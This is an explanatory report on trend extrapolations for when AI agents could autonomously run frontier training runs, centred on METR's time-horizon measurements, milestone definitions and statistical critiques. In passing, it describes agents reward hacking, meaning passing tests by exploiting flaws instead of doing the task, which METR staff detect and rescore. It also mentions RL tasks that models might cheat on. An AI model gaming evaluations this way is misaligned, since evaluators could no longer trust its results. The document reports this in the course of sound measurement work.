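# Trend Extrapolations for When AI Agents Could Run Frontier Training Autonomously

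## What the forecasts try to date

Trend extrapolation, one of the simplest forecasting methods, fits a curve to several years of measurements and extends it. Between 2024 and 2026, a number of researchers used it to estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work of the engineers and researchers who build them. These forecasts concern AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can write code, run it, read the output and continue through many steps without a person typing each instruction. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

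People care about the date because of a feedback loop. Better AI systems act as a larger, faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Chan and colleagues think this loop could compress years of progress into months, though they also list possible constraints, including the supply of computing power ("compute") and the length of training runs.

An AI that could run frontier training by itself would close much of that loop. A frontier training run is the full process of producing a model at the leading edge of capability, from data and pretraining to reinforcement learning and evaluation. Very few forecasts date an AI that could do all of this. Most date a related milestone, such as an AI that replaces a company's programmers. How closely that milestone approximates autonomous training depends on what a training run involves.

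### The work in a training run

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, provides a useful list of the work involved. It groups more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. It considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, recur at every stage. Describing the work in order therefore makes it seem tidier than it is, but still helps explain it.

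Engineers first collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. Historically, most of this data came from the internet and from human experts demonstrating tasks, but companies now also use synthetic data, which other models generate.

The next step is to design the model's structure, the data mixture, and the settings that govern how fast the model learns. Testing every idea at full size would take too much compute, so researchers run small experiments and extrapolate from them. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases, but that low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. Much depends on choosing the right experiments and interpreting them correctly, a skill researchers call research taste.

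To launch a run, engineers need training code that spreads one model over thousands of chips and keeps them in step. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of its data, can take three months or more. Someone has to watch the run because chips fail, connections drop, and the model's prediction error can jump for no obvious reason. Epoch AI lists the monitoring of runs (catching problems as they emerge and restoring the run to health) separately from the upkeep of the cluster (keeping the hardware busy and quick to recover). Separating the tasks matters for automation because OpenAI's agents complete 79% of monitoring assignments on their own but only 35% of launches, according to company figures that Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

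Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes its own attempts at a task, an automatic check scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where checks are quick and reliable. It also requires engineers to build many practice tasks and make sure that a model cannot pass them by cheating.

Evaluation runs alongside all this and continues after it, as researchers test what the model can do and look for dangerous or unintended behaviour. Someone then decides whether to train a larger version, go back to the design, release the model or stop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company account of how its researchers use agents, states that people currently set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. It also states that a failure at any one step can hold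 up the entire loop, which matters for every forecast in this field. If an agent were superb at coding but poor at interpreting experiments, the pace of the loop would still depend on the humans who interpret them.

### Three levels of autonomy

"Running frontier training autonomously" could mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

At the execution level, people design the run and agents carry it out. The agents write any missing code, start the run, monitor it, restart it after a fault, run the tests and report the results. They make many decisions, but only bounded ones, such as which saved copy of the model to restart from.

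At the design level, agents work out the training recipe as well as execute it. They choose the small experiments, interpret the results and settle on a design. People still set the run's purpose and approve the spending.

At the successor level, agents produce a model better than themselves without human direction. They decide what to aim for and when the evidence is strong enough to justify committing a cluster for months. The new model then runs the next round.

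OpenAI's researchers have described work on the boundary between execution and design. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, and the models helped to implement them. Infobae reports that this changed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. People are not very good at reporting who thought of what, and these accounts come from the company that sells Codex. Still, they suggest that agents may begin to contribute to design in some parts of a training run before others.

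Researchers elsewhere picture a similar progression. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, and 17 of them expected AI to master programming first and research later. The paper divides the path into a stage where AI speeds researchers up, a stage where it handles sub-tasks while humans keep the overall direction, and a stage where it carries out complete research cycles. Handling sub-tasks corresponds roughly to the execution level. A complete research cycle could belong to the design level or the successor level, depending on who picked the question. (The authors invited 182 people, so those who agreed may be unusually interested in the subject.)

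Even the successor level covers a wide range. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence divides it into three levels according to what would happen to AI research if all the humans left. At "adequacy", the AIs would make some progress alone, even if slowly and wastefully. At "parity", losing the humans would slow research less than losing the AIs. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the humans. The post tentatively suggests that current agents fall short even of adequacy and would get stuck within weeks. It adds that AIs could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely manage it.

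Definitions matter in practice because, according to Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

### The milestones

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task of the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply. The paper was written for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Under the exact definition, the company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding tasks include implementing an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding to prioritize it. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first such system would have at least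 the research taste of a median frontier researcher, but the definition doesn't require this.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later moved to a less demanding milestone, the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Under the formal definition in *AI Futures Model* (2025), a company whose only coders are AIs would move as fast as one whose only coders are humans. The AIs may again use 5% of the compute, but the definition no longer requires 30-fold speed or 30-fold numbers. This is parity in Planned Obsolescence's sense, but only for programming.

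A superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI research, including choosing what to try, better than the best human researchers. The model's formal test requires slightly less than the name implies. The AI must be an automated coder. Its research taste, when it has 1% of the compute for this part of the work, must also equal that of a company whose researchers were all as skilled as its best one. An earlier version in AI 2027 also required the 30-fold speed and numbers.

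OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" but gives no numerical test for one. The company describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Fortune (2026) says the system could set its own research questions. OpenAI contrasts it with an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

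| Milestone | What the AI must do | Nearest level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task of the best engineer, 30 times faster and in far greater numbers | Execution |
| Automated coder | Replace all human coders without slowing the company below its pace with human coders and no AI | Execution |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, including the choice of experiments | Successor |
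| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision | Design |

The forecast milestones match the execution level only loosely, and that level could arrive before or after the coding milestones. Repeating a familiar kind of run with well-tested code does not require an AI that beats the best engineer at everything, so execution could come before either coding milestone. But it could also come later, because execution involves more than coding. An excellent programmer may still misjudge whether an odd curve in the third week of a run is a fault or a harmless fluctuation.

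The superhuman AI researcher milestone has a similar problem. Merely adequate agents might produce a slightly better successor, slowly and at great expense, long before they matched the best humans. The milestone also describes only what a system is able to do, and a company that owned such a system could keep people in charge of its training runs indefinitely.

### From a trend to a date

The forecasts combine four ingredients: a measured series, a fitted curve, a threshold, and an allowance for what the series leaves out.

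The most common series is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, devised. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the best agent has a time horizon of one hour, that the horizon doubles every six months, and that a forecaster thinks an automated coder needs about 1,000 hours. The wait is then

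doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon),

which comes to six months times ten doublings, or five years. A required horizon ten times as long would add a little over three doublings, about 20 months. Halving the doubling time would halve the wait.

METR can measure the current horizon, and past measurements constrain the doubling time, but no experiment shows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In the same document, Lifland's central estimate for the superhuman coder was ten years of work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half, a difference of about six doublings. Forecasters also revise their thresholds. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his requirement for the automated coder from three years to one because a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him, according to the project.

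The shape of the curve is also debatable. A steady doubling time gives exponential growth. The AI Futures Project prefers superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. It reasons that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

The allowance covers everything else. Growth in investment or chip production may slow, which would bend the trend down, while AI that speeds up AI research would bend it up. Lifland and Jurkovic add time for making agents fast and cheap enough, and subtract some because companies may have better models in-house than the public ones METR tested. In a second method, they start with scores on a set of machine-learning engineering tests and add months for each way the job differs from the tests: larger codebases, vaguer instructions, and several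 projects that depend on one another. Real training runs have these features, and the forecasters had much less data on most of them than on the trend itself.

Epoch AI complains that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Some extrapolate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and then have to guess how much an AI would need to match a top researcher. Time-horizon tests resemble research more closely, but they miss much of what makes it hard, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

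Two other measures come up repeatedly. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a piece of work or, for a whole laboratory, AI progress. The laboratory's figure can be much smaller, because faster coding does not make experiments finish sooner. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. This is possible because scores in quite different subjects tend to rise together, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains.

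Uplift is close to what forecasters care about, which is why METR's *A simpler AI timelines model* (2026) prefers it to the time horizon. But its model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so its author interprets the result as a date for either the automated coder or the superhuman AI researcher.

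## How AI time horizons are measured

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together. If so, agents should fail more often at jobs that take people longer. METR found that they did, and that the time a human expert needed strongly predicted whether an agent would succeed.

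A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. When an agent succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a person would, partly because it can often write a program in one go.

### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method in full. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper, which added newer models. The 170 tasks came from three suites.

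The largest source of tasks was HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions, are single steps that take a person from one to 30 seconds. METR wrote these because models released before 2023 could complete almost none of the longer tasks.

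One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run faster on graphics chips, aiming for a 30-fold speedup.

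Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic check of the result, which much real work lacks.

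### Timing the humans

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 (51%) succeeded. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours, because slow attempts raise it more. The RE-Bench tasks are all rated at eight hours. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no human timings to use and relied on estimates.

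The hired professionals start each task without already knowing the project. When METR tried the method on problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Running the agents

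A language model cannot do these tasks without tools, so METR runs it in a scaffold, a program that lets the model issue commands and feeds the results back to it. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run it on a larger, separate test set.

Researchers run the agent on each task several separate times, because it may succeed once and fail the next time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR has since used six. Each run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

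METR scores every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have a natural pass mark. Others have a range of possible scores, so the researchers set a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, this threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, and an agent that scores slightly below it fails.

Staff also look for reward hacking, getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

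### Reading off a horizon

METR now has a length for every task and a success rate for the agent on each one. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human. Fitting the curve to each agent's results separately gives that agent's *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

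A hypothetical agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of one hour. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Those odds are equally far from even, so the 50% point lies halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. That midpoint is one hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours.

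The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, since the agent succeeds 80% of the time at that length. In general, the 80% horizon equals *h* ÷ 4^(1/β), and in this example β is 1. METR fits its curves the same way but with many more tasks, so the curve passes near the points without going through them all.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. Horizons at still higher reliability are very short, and with a β of 1, the invented agent's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

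An agent with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still do much better on some tasks of that length than on others, because the time a task takes people is only part of what makes it hard for a model. METR looked at how an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

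Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 variants therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The logistic curve is only an approximation. Kwa and colleagues call the fit "fairly good" but note a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and longer ones. A later reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), finds a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

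### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to fit a straight line through the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date:

log *h* = *a* + *b* × date.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope *b*, or about 0.69 ÷ *b*.

In the revised paper, the 50% horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The line fitted to all the frontier models gives a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon was much shorter throughout but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

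To get the confidence interval, the researchers randomly resample task families, then tasks, then runs from their data, refit everything, and repeat this 10,000 times. The resulting uncertainty is much larger for a single model's horizon than for the trend. If the suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the slope barely changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) similarly found that allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

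METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date. Both fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential trend. But there were already signs that a doubling time of seven months might be too long for recent models. o3 lay well above the exponential trend line, and the models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based only on 2024 and 2025, because it included just seven frontier models.

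### Time Horizon 1.1

By late 2025 METR was running short of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on.

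The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and the other durations were estimates, so the tasks that mattered most for new models had the least human data.

METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under the original version (TH1). Older models mostly went down and newer ones went up:

| Model | 50% horizon, TH1 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 |
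|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

These changes were within the original error bars, but together they made the trend steeper. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, a span of 32 months, the horizon doubled about 5.7 times under TH1 and 6.5 times under TH1.1. The switch to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

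The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable than it seems. METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines use the same values for the earliest models.

At the same time, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the move had also affected the results, METR ran three models on the new suite in both systems and found nearly identical horizons. It attributes most of the change to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It also thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so TH1 and TH1.1 measure slightly different things.

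On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularization used to fit its curves. Regularization is a penalty that discourages extreme values when a curve has little data to constrain it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It makes sense that recent models were the most affected, because too strong a penalty flattens the curve, and when a model already passes most tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The January figures, including those in the table above, predate the correction.

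### Running out of long tasks

Estimating the 50% point well requires both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures to indicate where the curve should fall, and a handful of long tasks largely determines the result. Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to this point in January, when its TH1.1 horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

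On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR also excludes models above that limit from its trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on software economics that reuses METR's data, likewise excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours.

The rule keeps bad measurements out of the fit, but it also removes the strongest models. Once the strongest models all have time horizons above 16 hours, the fitted line can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

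### The November 2026 update

METR published results from a new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, probably because timing people on them would be expensive. One attempt at a month-long task would take about 167 hours of a professional's time, and if people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, METR would have to pay for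 about two attempts to get one usable time. However, an error in the estimates also makes the measured horizon wrong for any model whose horizon depends on those tasks.

Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially on the new suite, though models remained weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), which is shorter than in the TH1.1 trend since 2023 but longer than in the trend since 2024. The difference from the trend since 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed after January, because the tasks changed as well as the models.

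The original plot, from March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling every seven months, not every four as Newsroom America says. Later models gave a figure closer to four months. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by a little over three and a four-month one multiplies it by eight, so the two lead to very different forecasts.

The table below gives the main estimates for the 50% horizon, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them. The TH1 rows include models released up to November 2025, so they differ from the paper's figures for the same suite.

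| Suite version | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, revised 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| TH1, revised 2025 paper | 2024 only | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| TH1 | Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| TH1.1, before the March correction | Since 2019, with TH1 values for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
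| TH1.1, before the March correction | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| TH1.1, before the March correction | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| TH2 | Fit reported in November 2026 | About 110 days | 10 times |

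## How far the horizon measurements can be trusted

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's paper, thinks people overstate the precision of time horizons and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. He lists the method's weaknesses in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) but still defends its main result. Outside critics go further, and several statisticians have reanalysed the data.

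### Too few long tasks

The original suite contained only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. The best models' horizons fell in that range for most of 2025, so their estimates depended largely on those few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four hours, and the fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. Replacing a few of these tasks could have changed that figure noticeably.

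METR's confidence intervals allow for this. According to Kwa, they have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original suite gave an estimate of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR (2026) reported that the additional long tasks in its new suite, TH1.1, lowered the top of that interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

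The improvement was soon inadequate for newer models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this uncertainty made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but she still decided that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year had been much too conservative.

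In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry tested how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon. He recalculated each horizon without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of these problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the model may just be very good at this type of problem.

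### The fitted curve

METR's logistic curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but models occasionally do. Fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon, just as the regularization mistake did. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell by a quarter even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

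Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. Most of his changes lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, as the table shows.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as a success | About 9 hours |
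| Same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these figures lie within METR's interval, though the last one is only just inside it. They suggest that the headline horizons of the strongest models in early 2026 were more likely too long than too short. Other models' horizons depended less on the choice of curve, because their 50% points were further from the longest tasks in the suite.

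The 80% horizon is even less certain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% figures are roughly ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and at an 80% success rate the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. His model gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of less than a minute, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR had reported. People who work with METR replied that its curves already reflect this variation, because METR fits them to the results on all the tasks. One of them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method, but the disagreement over the numbers remained.

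In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, calls 50% reliability a low bar and notes that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Kwa agrees that a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand all shorter tasks to AI, since some jobs are only worth automating at 98% reliability or more. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole TH1.1 suite contains.

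### The people who set the times

Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, directs his harshest criticism at the human timings. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he calculates that it got about three successful timings per HCAST task. He calls generalising from so few people "unscientific in the extreme". METR also paid by the hour, which gave testers a reason to work slowly, but it offered bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully, including one for beating everyone else's time. The net effect of the pay is therefore hard to guess.

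If METR's testers were slow by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be longer but the doubling time would not change, so bias matters most if it differs between short and long tasks. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers.

The random errors are large too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For lengths that researchers estimated without a usable timing, the factor is four. These errors bias the results upward for models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. Barry's rough correction lowers the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but he could not rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%. He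 found little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

Accounting for failed attempts, by contrast, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, according to a reanalysis ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026. METR averages only the successful attempts, but someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer than six hours to finish. According to Kwa, METR left failures out because testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. Using an arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would also make the recorded times about 25% longer.

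### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Marcus and Davis (2025), in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praise the care METR took over its problems but regard the time people take on a task as an arbitrary scale. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends mostly on its length, but answering a question can take more or less time depending on the subject, the person and much else. METR reported a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4. Marcus and Davis suggest that one reasonable set of such tasks could give a horizon of 30 seconds and another 20 minutes.

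They are right that the level depends on the tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats its horizons as specific to the puzzles and the human baseline it used. Kwa reports much bigger differences between fields. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A freelance job's price should roughly track the hours involved, but OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, and Kwa doesn't know why.

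An arbitrary level can still support a meaningful trend, provided that tasks which take people longer are consistently harder for AI. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026. They used the results of 26 models on the TH1.1 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. One of their two alternatives replaces that line with a flexible curve, *f*:

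log-odds of success = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*).

Here *t* is the human time, α is the individual model's ability, and β is a slope that all the models share. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape but require that difficulty never falls as human time rises.

Tasks' difficulty for AI rose in close to a straight line with the time they take people, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. A small gain in ability can therefore lengthen a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger gain.

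Both of Nguyen and Fithian's alternatives predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincided for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's ability, α, on a suitable scale, the points almost matched METR's horizons. So METR's chart may track ability quite well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

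The shape of *f* matters more for forecasts, because the TH1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. If *f* is flat again beyond that length, horizons would shoot up without ability improving any faster, and if it is steep, they would stall while models kept improving.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Kwa notes that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects involve other people. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do a three-year project alone, or only that it could do one with the usual feedback from a manager. METR's tasks don't include exchanges with a person, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

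### Tidy tasks

Witkin also objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own account of how they differ from real work. A program scores the result, the agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes are rarely costly, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. In the original study, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. However, Kwa and colleagues found similar but noisier trends in various subsets of the tasks. Models can improve steadily and still score low on messy tasks, but those low scores make the headline horizon a poor guide to what a model can do in an office.

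Automatic scoring can also lead METR to overestimate real-world performance. Kwa points out that companies can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning, and they train models extensively on such tasks. To avoid the overestimate, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) similarly argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that need human judges. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

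Models may also have seen some of the answers. Witkin checked 35 of the HCAST task families and found 11 with public solutions and another 10 with public tasks but no public solutions. Barry's comparison suggests that this had little effect on most models' horizons, although he counted fewer tasks as public than Witkin did. His comparison doesn't address the possibility that companies trained models on very similar problems. Because HCAST's task descriptions are public, a company could do this without using any METR answers, and perhaps without intending to improve its METR score.

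Defenders of the trend reply that other benchmarks show the same pattern. In a discussion on Transformer, which ran his article, Witkin answers that many of those benchmarks rely on guessed human times and that companies train models to do well on them too. If so, the agreement of so many benchmarks with METR's results is weaker evidence than it seems.

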